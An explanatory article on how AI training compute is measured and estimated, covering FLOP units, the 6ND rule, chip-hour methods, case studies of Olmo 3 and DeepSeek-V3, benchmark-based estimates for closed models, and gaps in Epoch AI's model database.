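# Growth of AI training compute since 2018 and the rise of inference rented through APIs

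## What is training compute?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases of AI models and chips, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It also estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

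Few organisations can pay for training on that scale. Most people and firms use AI by sending requests to a model that someone else trained and runs, either in an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive an answer. Answering requests and running experiments before training also take computation. "The compute used by a model" can therefore mean amounts that differ severalfold or more.

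### From raw text to an answer

Most leading developers publish little about how they train their models, but the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI released the training data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models along with the finished models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Readers can therefore follow one model through its entire training.

The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Running the model mostly involves multiplying numbers that represent the text by parameters and adding the products. The total number of operations therefore grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of text.

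The team first collected web pages, academic PDFs and computer code, removed duplicates, and drew a training mix of about 6 trillion tokens from a pool of 9 trillion. A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, on average a little shorter than an English word. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with a number.

Pre-training came next and was the longest stage. The model receives a stretch of text, here up to 8,192 tokens, and at every position computes a probability for each token that could come next. The training software compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows, calculates how each parameter contributed to the error, and shifts all the parameters slightly to reduce it. The team made one adjustment per batch of about 8 million tokens, or nearly 700,000 adjustments over 5.5 trillion tokens. Pre-training ran on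 512 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a widely used AI processor, for about nine and a half days, then on 1,024 of them for another 35. Two short stages followed, one on text richer in mathematics, code and question answering, the other on long documents. The result was a base model, which can continue a text but needs more work to become a good assistant.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. For the "Think" version of Olmo 3, the team first trained it on example answers that included written-out reasoning (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of better and worse answers (preference optimisation). The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers to a set of problems, a program or another model scores them, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics, the score can depend only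 on whether the final result is right.

Reinforcement learning requires a model to generate a lot of text. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the energy used to build Olmo 3 and found that the answers it generated during reinforcement learning averaged more than 10,000 tokens each. Generating them took 87% of the energy for the post-training specific to the 32-billion-parameter Think model. Pre-training was still far larger than post-training. About 47 of the 56 days between the start of training and the evaluation of the first Think model went to the base model. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of the whole period at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour.

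Inference means running the trained model, with its parameters fixed, to answer requests. The tokenizer splits a user's question into tokens, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and the software picks one and appends it to the text. The last two steps repeat until the software picks a token that marks the end. Olmo 3 Think generates a passage of reasoning before its answer, while Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. Each token requires another pass through the model, so a long chain of reasoning takes more computation than a short reply.

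### Quantities and rates

FLOP measures an amount of work and FLOP/s measures a speed, as litres measure water and litres per second measure its flow. Multiplying FLOP/s by a time in seconds therefore gives FLOP. The abbreviation "FLOPs" is confusing because many writers use it for the amount and "FLOPS", with a capital S, for the speed. The forum post *Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs”* recommends writing FLOP or FLOP/s instead. Confusion also arises because chips can multiply two numbers and add the result to a third in one step. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents how the institute fills in its model database, counts this step as two FLOP, as chip makers usually do.

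By this count, an H100 has a peak speed of about 989 teraFLOP/s (9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second) on the 16-bit numbers common in training, according to Glenn Lockwood's notes on *peak FLOPS*. Real training runs fall well short of the peak. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reached about 41% of it during pre-training because the chips spent time waiting for data or for one another.

Older papers often use a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) made familiar. It is the work done by a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for one day:

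10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 86,400 seconds = 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The petaflop/s-day is an amount of computation, despite the "per second" in its name. One H100 running at its 16-bit peak would do almost exactly one a day. OpenAI estimated 0.0058 petaflop/s-days for AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that was trained on two consumer graphics cards in under a week. Olmo 3's pre-training took about 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 12,200 petaflop/s-days, using the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token. That is about two million times as much as AlexNet, and Grok 4 used nearly 500 times as much as Olmo 3.

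An amount of computation does not show how long the work takes, as Lennart Heim notes in *Transformative AI and Compute*. Olmo 3's pre-training lasted more than six weeks, but an equally efficient cluster of 100,000 H100s could in principle do it in about ten hours with the same training compute.

The usual unit for the size of a fleet of chips is the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines a chip's H100e as its rated number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's 1,979 teraFLOP/s. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 teraFLOP/s, counts as about 0.66 H100e, and Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as 2.53. A million H100e could be a million H100s or roughly 400,000 GB200s.

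A fleet's H100e is a theoretical rate. It leaves out memory and networking, which often determine how much of a chip's speed a training run can use, and it is based on 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast as 16-bit. Multiplying H100e by the length of a training run therefore overstates the work done, unless one also allows for the number format and idle capacity. Epoch AI counts an operation the same at any precision in its training-compute figures.

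### The final run, the research behind it and the answers after it

Training compute in the strict sense covers the final training run, which produces the model that the developer releases. Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's spending separates this run from the experimental runs, sometimes called "derisking runs", that prepare for it. The final run properly includes both pre-training and post-training, but published figures vary in whether they count both, so two sources can give different numbers for the same model without either being wrong. Epoch AI's database counts the pre-training of any base model that a developer builds on, but records fine-tuning in a separate column.

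Even with complete records, it is hard to say exactly which training belongs to the final run. During supervised fine-tuning, the Olmo team trained four candidates side by side with different settings before choosing a version to continue with. After the first release, the team continued the best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think.

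R&D compute is all the compute a developer uses to create models, including final runs, experiments, failed attempts, unreleased models and the generation of synthetic training data. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues counted 1.49 million H100-hours for the final runs of the whole family (two model sizes in several versions) and 6.85 million for development, or 82.2% of the combined total. Generating synthetic data took about 4.9 million more hours on a slower type of chip. They list these hours separately because they are not comparable to H100-hours.

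Development's share varied widely by stage. It took 68.5% of the chip-hours in pre-training, where the final run is far larger than the tests before it, and more than 91% in each of the post-training stages. In an earlier project that focused on pre-training, the group had put the overall share at about half, so there is no fixed multiplier for converting a final run into an R&D total. Chip-hours are also an imperfect proxy for FLOP, because the chips that update the parameters during reinforcement learning were idle about three quarters of the time while the model generated answers. However, development's share is almost the same, at 80.9%, when measured by chip energy.

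Inference compute has no fixed total, because the final training run happens once but inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model. A small model with a hundred million users can require far more compute for inference than for training, while a very large model that its developer never releases may require very little for inference.

These accounts distinguish training from inference by the purpose of the work, since the calculation can be the same. Morrison and colleagues describe the generation of practice answers in reinforcement learning as "functionally identical to large-scale inference deployment", but it counts as training compute because it serves to improve the model. Generating synthetic data counts as R&D compute for the same reason. The same chips can often do either job. In 2018 OpenAI said that most neural-network computation was still going to inference, and took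 this as a reason to expect bigger training runs, since companies could switch some of those chips to training.

A developer's fleet, by contrast, is capacity that it can divide among all these uses. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a laboratory with a million H100e could do dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once. A report that a company has acquired such a fleet therefore gives an upper limit on its next model's training compute, usually a loose one.

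### Growth rates and doubling times

Some authors state growth as a yearly factor and others as a doubling time. If training compute multiplies by g every year, then after t years it has multiplied by gᵗ. Setting gᵗ equal to 2 and solving for t gives ln 2 / ln g years, or in months:

doubling time = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

Compute that grows by a factor of 5 each year doubles every 5.2 months (12 × ln 2 / ln 5). Conversely, a doubling time of d months corresponds to a yearly factor of 2^(12/d). A third convention gives growth in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten, per year, which is the base-10 logarithm of the yearly factor.

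| Yearly factor | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.41× | 24 months | 0.15 |
| 2.5× | 9.1 months | 0.40 |
| 4× | 6.0 months | 0.60 |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 1.00 |
| 11.5× | 3.4 months | 1.06 |

The top row is the two-year doubling that OpenAI gives for Moore's law, the historical trend in computer chips. The bottom row is the doubling time that OpenAI found for the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018, which it also described as roughly a factor of 10 each year. A modest disagreement about the yearly rate soon becomes a large one about the size of future models. Over five years, the rounded factor of 10 compounds to 100,000, and a factor of 11.5 to about 200,000. Five years at 4× a year multiply compute by about 1,000, and five years at 5× by about 3,100.

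### Why forecasters track it

In 2018, OpenAI named algorithms, data and compute as three inputs to AI progress, and singled out compute because it is "unusually quantifiable". Training compute has also grown steadily enough since 2020 for Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* to describe its growth with a single rate, and models trained with more of it have tended to perform better. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They attributed 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute, but only about a third of the differences across all the models, where technique matters more. Their data end in March 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that since about then, improvements have come increasingly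 from post-training and extra computation during use, neither of which is included in a count of pre-training operations.

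## How is a model's training compute estimated?

Developers rarely report the training compute of their models, so most published figures are estimates by outsiders. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describe two ways to make them. One is to calculate the number of operations from the sizes of the model and its training text. The other is to multiply the speed of the chips by how long the developer used them. If the developer doesn't disclose the information needed for either method, estimators have to rely on the model's test scores or its resemblance to other models, which is much less accurate.

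### Counting operations

In the forward pass, the model turns its input into a prediction. This takes 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, one for a multiplication and one for an addition.

Training adds a backward pass, in which every layer makes two calculations. It works out how the error changes with its parameters, so that the training software can adjust them, and how the error changes with its input, so that the layer before it can do the same in turn. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, which brings the backward pass to 4 FLOP per parameter. The adjustment itself adds very little because it happens only once per batch. Together the two passes give

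C ≈ (2 + 4) × N × D = 6ND

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters that each token uses, and D is the number of tokens that the model processes in training. A text that the model reads twice counts twice.

GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, has 175 billion parameters and processed 300 billion tokens in training:

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) did the same calculation in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3. They used a more exact parameter count, 174.6 billion, and got 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. They also estimated the training compute of Google's T5, which has one half for reading the input and another for writing the output. Each token passes through only one half, so they counted 3 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6.

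Many newer models use a much smaller part of themselves for each token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small subnetworks called experts, and the model sends each token to eight of them, plus one that all tokens share. Only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are therefore active for any one token, and N in the formula is the active number. For 14.8 trillion training tokens:

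6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high. It would also wrongly put the model over the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, above which a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities".

The formula leaves out part of the computation for attention, the operation that relates each token to the ones before it. The compute that attention uses depends on the length of the text as well as the number of parameters. Brown and colleagues ignored it because it was usually less than 10% of the total in the models they looked at. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that 6ND gives with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵. The 6ND figure is only about 6% lower, even though about 5% of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens.

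Attention accounts for a larger share of training compute in a mixture-of-experts model, because fewer parameters are active. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a May 2025 paper by Zhao, Deng and colleagues at DeepSeek, reports that training V3 on texts of 4,096 tokens takes about 250 billion FLOP per token, where 6N gives 222 billion. For its predecessor V2, which has 21 billion active parameters, the paper reports 155 billion, where 6N gives 126 billion. The formula is almost exact for the 405-billion-parameter Llama model and about 10% too high for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba. An error of 10 or 20% is small compared with the uncertainty about N and D when a model's developer publishes neither.

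The 6ND rule also applies only to language models and similar models. An image-recognition network such as AlexNet applies the same parameters at many positions in a picture, so it performs far more than 2 FLOP per parameter, and the estimator has to count its operations layer by layer.

### Working from the chips

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

C = number of chips × training time × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

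Utilisation is the hardest of the four for outsiders to know. OpenAI usually assumed 33% in *AI and compute* (2018), the source of the AlexNet figure quoted earlier. Epoch AI now considers 30–50% typical of large training runs, and Erben and colleagues give a wider range of 20–60%.

DeepSeek-V3 allows a check of one method against the other, because DeepSeek published the chip-hours as well as the parameters and tokens. It trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower links between chips to comply with export rules. Each trillion tokens took about 180,000 chip-hours, as Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* recounts, so 14.8 trillion took 2.66 million. (DeepSeek's total of 2.788 million hours includes the later stages of training.) The H800's peak speed on 16-bit numbers is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the same as the H100's. At full speed the chips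 would have performed

(2.66 × 10⁶ hours) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) = 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Someone who knew only the chip-hours and assumed a utilisation of 30–50% would have estimated between 2.8 and 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a range that contains the operation count. Setting the two methods equal and solving for utilisation gives

U = (3.3 × 10²⁴) / (9.5 × 10²⁴) ≈ 35%

This result bears on a dispute from January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and many commentators suspected the company of understating what the training had cost. A utilisation of 35% is ordinary. If DeepSeek had reported 800,000 hours, the implied utilisation would have been above 100%, which is impossible. However, the check cannot prove that the reported hours are true. If the run had taken twice as long, utilisation would have been about 17%, which is poor but feasible. DeepSeek could also have passed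 the check by understating its tokens and hours in the same proportion, since it supplied all the inputs. The result does make a large misstatement of one number alone less likely. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators use the same kind of comparison to check what developers declare.

The paper by Zhao and colleagues came out four months after Epoch AI's analysis and provides a test of it. While comparing two network designs, they measured V3's training speed at 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips. That is 3.67 days per trillion tokens, in line with the 3.7 days that DeepSeek had reported at first. It works out at about 1,540 tokens per chip per second, which can be turned into FLOP in several ways:

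| What the count includes | FLOP per token | Total for 14.8 trillion tokens | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters only (6N) | 222 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 35% |
| Parameters and attention to earlier tokens | 250 billion | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 39% |
| Parameters and the full attention grid | 280 billion | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 44% |

The last two rows differ because some engineers count every pair of tokens, even though a token in such a model attends only to itself and the tokens before it. Zhao and colleagues report utilisation under both conventions. The outside estimate was about a tenth below their stricter count of 3.7 × 10²⁴, and attention accounts for the entire difference.

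The test was easy because Epoch AI already had the parameter and token counts from DeepSeek. V3 did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, so Epoch AI calculated utilisation against the chips' 8-bit peak. It got 23%, wrongly assuming that the chips were the slower plug-in card version. Zhao and colleagues describe the faster server version. If that version's 8-bit peak equals the H100's, utilisation was about 17%. The mistake did not affect the compute estimate, which came from counting operations, but it would have affected a hardware estimate that used the same peak.

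The two methods also gave similar results in other comparisons. OpenAI's two estimates for each of five models from 2012 to 2017 differ by less than a factor of 1.5. For AlexNet, the operation count was about 7% below the hardware figure. In a 2022 comparison, Epoch AI found differences of at most a factor of 1.7. Erben and colleagues cite a maximum difference of about a factor of two, even where the estimators had to guess some inputs. These comparisons cover only models about which enough is known to try both methods, so they probably understate the error for secretive developers' models, for which outsiders may also have to guess the number of chips and the length of the training run.

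The better method depends on what information the estimator can get. Epoch AI prefers counting operations when it can, because it rarely knows a run's utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method to regulators, who could ask the developer for its utilisation records and would not need to see its architecture or data. The hardware method also counts everything that runs on the chips, however unusual the training procedure. But it cannot separate one kind of work from another on the same chip, or include work that the developer bought from another company through an API.

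### Inferring compute from test scores

Anthropic did not publish the number of parameters, training tokens or chip-hours for Claude 3 Opus, its largest model of early 2024. Epoch AI estimates the model's training compute at 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and labels the estimate "low-precision". It inferred the figure from the model's results on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models.

For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models whose training compute is known, so that a given amount of compute C predicts a score s = f(C). It then uses the curve in reverse, C = f⁻¹(s), to find the compute that would normally produce the score of the model being estimated. The final estimate is the median of these results across all the benchmarks for which the model has a score.

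This assumes that the unknown model gets about as much performance from each unit of compute as the models behind the curve. Developers' methods improve over time, so Epoch AI restricted the reference group to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. To test the procedure, it removed models with known compute from the data one at a time, or in one case as a family, and estimated them from the rest:

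| Model left out | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate from benchmarks (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |

Across all the tests, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0 for the error. With a fivefold error in either direction, the training compute of Claude 3 Opus could be anywhere from 3 × 10²⁴ to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest errors can arise when a model scores much better than its compute would predict, as DeepSeek-V2 did, because the curve then gives too high a figure. The curve would also overestimate Claude's compute if Anthropic's training methods were more efficient than those of the reference models. The tests cannot rule this out because they include only models with known compute.

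Epoch AI declined to use the procedure in several cases. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 score higher by computing more while they answer, so a high score does not necessarily reflect more training. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro was newer than the models used to fit the curve and probably benefited from better techniques, which would have inflated its estimate.

Compute estimates based on benchmark scores are circular when used to study how compute affects capability. If an estimate uses a single benchmark, the model falls exactly on the curve used to estimate its compute. Adding such models to a chart of scores against compute makes the relationship look tighter without adding any evidence for it. These estimates also hide algorithmic progress, because a developer that gets better scores from the same compute will appear to have used more. Epoch AI therefore says to exclude them from such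 analyses, and its database records the estimation method so that users can filter them out. Studies that divide performance between compute and technique, such as that of Mertens and colleagues, need compute figures that were not derived from performance.

Remarks about cost provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's benchmark estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the model cost "a few $10M's to train". At $2 per H100-hour, $30 million buys 15 million hours. At 40% of the chip's peak 16-bit speed, those hours yield about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is within a factor of two of the benchmark estimate. This agreement is only mild support, since "a few" could mean $20 million or $50 million and the price per hour is a guess. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI used a similar remark to estimate a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶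 FLOP.

Estimates made by comparison with other models can be even rougher. Epoch AI put Claude Opus 4 between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, reasoning mainly that it was larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and might be on the scale of GPT-4.5 or Grok 3. Such a figure is based more on informed opinion than on measurement.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes much of the text that it learns from, so the size of a collected dataset no longer gives the number of tokens. An estimate has to include every answer that the model generates, good or bad. For R1, Epoch AI multiplied the number of updates to the model by the number of questions per update, the number of answers per question and the average length of an answer:

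8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 ≈ 2 trillion tokens

It then assumed 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, with the usual 4 for the backward pass and another 4 for generating the token. The generation figure is twice the normal one because V3's attention design needs about as much arithmetic at this length as its parameters do. With 37 billion active parameters, the total is about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, a little under a fifth of V3's pre-training compute.

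The main uncertainty is the number of questions and answers per update. DeepSeek's paper on R1 did not give these numbers, so Epoch AI took them from the company's earlier work. If DeepSeek used 512 questions per update, the estimate falls by half. Less is known about R1's second round of reinforcement learning, and the estimate doubles if that round was as large as the first. The estimate also leaves out any compute used by models that graded the answers. An estimate of reinforcement-learning compute can therefore easily be off by a factor of two, even for a developer as open as DeepSeek.

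Estimating compute from chip-hours is harder for reinforcement learning, because utilisation is much lower than in pre-training. The model generates text one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch parameters and stored results from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a utilisation of 15–35% for pre-training on H800s. For reinforcement learning, it gives 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of those last two ranges are about a factor of three apart, so conversions between chip-hours and FLOP that use them would differ by the same factor.

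The share of reinforcement learning in a model's training therefore depends on whether it is measured in FLOP or chip time, since a run that uses a fifth of the FLOP can take up half of the chip time. Epoch AI calculated in January 2025 that R1's reinforcement learning would have taken as many chip-hours as its pre-training only if utilisation had been five times lower, at around 5%. It judged this unrealistic, given how fast DeepSeek was serving R1 to customers. Denain and Wu consider utilisation that low quite possible, and the idle chips in the Olmo 3 project support this view. Epoch AI may well have been right about DeepSeek, whose engineers are unusually good at using their hardware, but its reasoning does not apply to developers in general.

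### Number formats

A fast 8-bit operation and a slower 16-bit operation each count as one operation, so two models with equal training compute may have needed very different amounts of chip time.

In the hardware method, the peak speed to use depends on the number format. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on a single chip. Its developers did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's specialised matrix units, and these details could change the estimate by a factor of four. DeepSeek-V3's training run mixed formats, using 8 bits for many of the matrix multiplications and 16 bits for other parts.

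Zhao and colleagues point out that developers have used 4-bit formats mostly for inference, to save memory. These formats can also affect training estimates, because a developer could generate practice answers in 8 or 4 bits and then update the model in 16 bits. Ordinary utilisation records do not separate the two kinds of work when they run on the same chip. In such cases, Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators assume the peak speed of the smallest format and accept that the estimate may be too high.

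### Restarts, abandoned runs and older base models

If a run goes wrong and the developer returns to an earlier saved version, the chips process some of the text again. Chip-hours include this repeated work, but the published number of training tokens usually does not. DeepSeek says it never had to return to an earlier version while training V3. Simple hardware failures seem to have little effect. During the training of Llama 3, a chip failed about every three hours, and Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this lowered utilisation by only about 1%.

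Abandoned runs and trials of different settings, which count as R&D compute, are a larger omission. Epoch AI recommends leaving them out of a model's training compute, partly because developers seldom report them and partly because reproducing the model would only require the final version.

Epoch AI counts a base model's pre-training as part of the training compute of any model built on it. R1 was built on V3, so its total of about 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP includes V3's pre-training as well as one round of reinforcement learning. Adding the figures for V3 and R1 would count that pre-training twice and give 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, although the chips performed only 3.9 × 10²⁴. Denain and Wu count each base model once when they add up a company's training runs, and anyone who sums entries from a database has to do the same.

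Developing a model may also involve training other models. For R1, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to earlier copies of V3, then used their answers as training examples for the released model. The reinforcement learning on those copies never changed R1's own parameters. Erben and colleagues would include all computation that contributes directly to updating a released model, with exceptions only under explicit criteria, but "directly" could be read to include or exclude this work. With closed models, outsiders often do not know whether a release was built on an older base. Epoch AI considers it likely that o1 was built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, but gives no figure for o1's training compute.

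### How uncertain is a single estimate?

Epoch AI's database gives each entry a confidence label that stands for a 90% interval. The last column below shows how long training compute takes to grow by the same factor at a rate of 5× a year.

| Label | 90% interval | Range around an estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP | Equivalent growth at 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within a factor of 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ | 8 months |
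| Likely | within a factor of 10 | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ | 17 months |
| Speculative | within a factor of 31 | 3.2 × 10²³ to 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 26 months |

An estimate can still be labelled "Confident" if the chip-hours are known and only the utilisation is a guess. "Speculative" usually means that the training time and hardware are guesses too. Epoch AI's example is GPT-4, for which it relied on second-hand reports about the chips and the length of the run. The label describes the least certain of an entry's compute, parameters and dataset size, so the compute figure may be more certain than its label implies. The "low-precision" label on Claude 3 Opus comes from a separate list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which also labels GPT-4 "low-precision".

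Intervals this wide often make it impossible to tell which of two closed models from the same year took more compute. A trend across many models and several years is more reliable, provided the errors are independent and partly cancel out. Errors in benchmark estimates are not fully independent, because the estimates share the same curves and would all be too high if the closed developers had more efficient methods. Some entries also depend on others. The start-up Inflection said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which comes to 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP if Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is right. Epoch AI raised the figure to 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount Inflection had reported for the previous version, because the new model performed better.

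## What do the databases count, and what do they miss?

The largest public record of AI training runs is the AI Models database at Epoch AI. It grew out of *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, a 2022 paper by Jaime Sevilla, now the institute's director, and colleagues. To enter, a system must have reliable documentation and a component that learns, and someone must actually have trained it. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) put the total at more than 3,000 in September 2025. Epoch AI now counts 3,731 models, of which fewer than two in five have an estimate of training compute:

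| Group | Models | Share of the database |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 3,731 | 100% |
| With an estimate of training compute | 1,429 | 38% |
| Notable | 1,128 | 30% |
| Possibly above 10²³ FLOP | 521 | 14% |
| Frontier (top five by training compute at release) | 138 | 4% |

Many notable models have no compute estimate, and some models with an estimate are not notable, so charts of training compute use a much smaller sample than the total suggests. For its chart of growth since 2010, Epoch AI kept only notable models with both a date and a compute figure, which left 428 of more than 2,700 entries. The details needed for a hardware estimate are even scarcer. Epoch AI has the number of chips for 23% of its models, the training time for 15% and the utilisation for about 2%.

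Growth in the total number of entries is also a poor measure of growth in the field, because Epoch AI collected many of the non-notable entries while researching other subjects, such as algorithmic progress and AI for biology.

### What makes a model notable

Under Epoch AI's short definition, a model qualifies if it set a record on a recognised benchmark, has more than 1,000 citations, is historically important, or is in significant use. The full inclusion rules also allow models in for a high training cost or at the staff's discretion, but they set the citation threshold at 5,000. Epoch AI's website doesn't explain why the two thresholds differ.

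The citation rule favours older models and published research, because a paper usually needs years to collect thousands of citations and a model announced in a company blog post may never collect any. Historical importance also takes time to establish, since the evidence comes largely from textbooks, reviews and later models. The Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning machines, qualified on historical importance even though it has no paper of its own.

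Significant use means more than a million monthly active users. This threshold favours companies with a large existing audience, and outsiders can apply it only where they can estimate the number of users.

A record counts only if its benchmark has 100 citations, ten submissions from at least three research groups, or a peer-reviewed publication. This rule favours tasks on which many groups already compete. It also favours large models on general tests, where more compute tends to bring higher scores, but a small model can still hold a record in a specialised field. The notable models of 2023 in Epoch AI's growth table range from PeptideBERT, a biology model trained with 4.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, to Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which used about a billion times as much.

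The cost rule directly favors large models. A model qualifies if its training compute cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. The most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars by 2025, so the threshold is now a few million. When a model comes in several sizes, Epoch AI also prefers to list the version that used the most compute.

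Together, these rules cause large models to be overrepresented in the record of recent years. A very large model qualifies on the day of its release, while a small one may qualify only after it gains citations or users. Epoch AI aims to add prominent releases within days but says that less prominent ones can take months. A trend fitted to all notable models may therefore look too steep at its recent end until the smaller models are added. The delay matters less for a trend fitted only to the largest models, but at some point in 2026 Epoch AI changed its definition of "frontier" models from the top ten by training compute to the top five.

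### Small, private and fine-tuned models

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) gave a rough measure of what the notable set leaves out. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10²³ FLOP. Only 156 of them were notable, and only 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. Epoch AI therefore warned that, well below the frontier, the number of published models could easily be four times its projections for notable models.

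Each of the two filters removes roughly half the models, and together they produce this factor of four. The factor applies at a compute level more than a thousand times below the largest training run of the time. The gap should be much smaller near the frontier, where models attract attention and qualify on cost. The factor could also be too low, because the 324 are only the models the institute had found.

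A model that its developer never reveals cannot appear in the database. Fine-tuned models are public more often, but there are far too many to list. The database lists a base model for 709 of its entries. Anyone with suitable chips can fine-tune an open-weight model and publish the result. Uploads to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, have tripled since 2023, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

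Coverage also varies by field and period. In June 2026, Epoch AI listed 1,801 language models and 536 vision models from 2018 onwards, but only 215 models of any kind from before 2010. It considers its coverage of specialised fields such as audio generation worse. The gaps among smaller models will probably widen, because Epoch AI (2026) announced that it would prioritise the frontier and follow other development less closely. That is a sensible use of a small staff for studying the largest runs, but it will make the data less useful for studying the typical model.

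### Closed models since early 2025

The largest models are easy to identify, but their developers now publish little about how they trained them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness, nine of them about compute. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the topics companies disclosed least about.

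Part of that fall comes from changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time. But those changes do not explain why AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported 6 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute in 2024 and no figure in 2025. Even so, it had one of the three highest scores in 2025. xAI, the developer of Grok 4, which Epoch AI still lists as the largest known training run, shared the lowest score, 14 out of 100, with the image-generation company Midjourney.

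Epoch AI's growth table, which ends in September 2025, shows this effect. Its latest Claude model is Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its latest closed OpenAI model is GPT-4.5, both from February 2025. Its latest Gemini model is a year older. More than half of the entries after February 2025 are from Chinese or South Korean developers, many of which publish their parameter counts and training tokens. The table now covers companies that disclose such details better than it covers companies that train the largest models.

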